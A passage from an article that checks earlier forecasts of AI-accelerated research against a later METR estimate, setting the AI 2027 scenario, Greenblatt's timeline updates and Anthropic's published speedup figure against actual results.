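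Rewards for raising alarm can't explain low estimates from Greenblatt or from the AI Futures Project, which wants companies to pause or slow down. Both might have had some reason to avoid looking alarmist, but nobody has produced evidence of such a reason comparable to General Abrams's cable from Saigon.

Assumptions about how people work undermined METR's second trial more than they did any of these forecasts. Greenblatt's estimate explicitly allowed for people changing how they worked. The forecasting pilot came closer to making this kind of mistake. Its question was how forecasts would change if AI matched or beat human researchers, but Anthropic seems to have sped up while people still led most of its research.

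### Estimates that held up or ran high

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario, came closest to METR's result. It implied that AI would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.6 at the end of 2026, and METR's assessment implies a factor of 1.7 a few weeks before that date. Lifland and colleagues put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. The scenario also projected $18 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI in 2025, close to the actual figure of about $20 billion. The match on research speed could be luck, and the scenario was too high on other measures. For example, it projected that the best model would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5 percent.

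Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments that by August 2025 AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take people eight hours. This proved too fast. Progress that year was only about 50 percent faster than its historical rate, and he wrote that it had involved no very large jumps. He had considered the faster outcome plausible but not most likely, so it was an overestimate only for readers who expected it to happen.

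Anthropic's published figure also held up fairly well. According to Mowshowitz, the report released with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before his November article, put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Outsiders who had discounted the company's earlier staff surveys had reason to be cautious about this figure too, but it was closer to METR's later estimate than most of the outsiders' estimates were.
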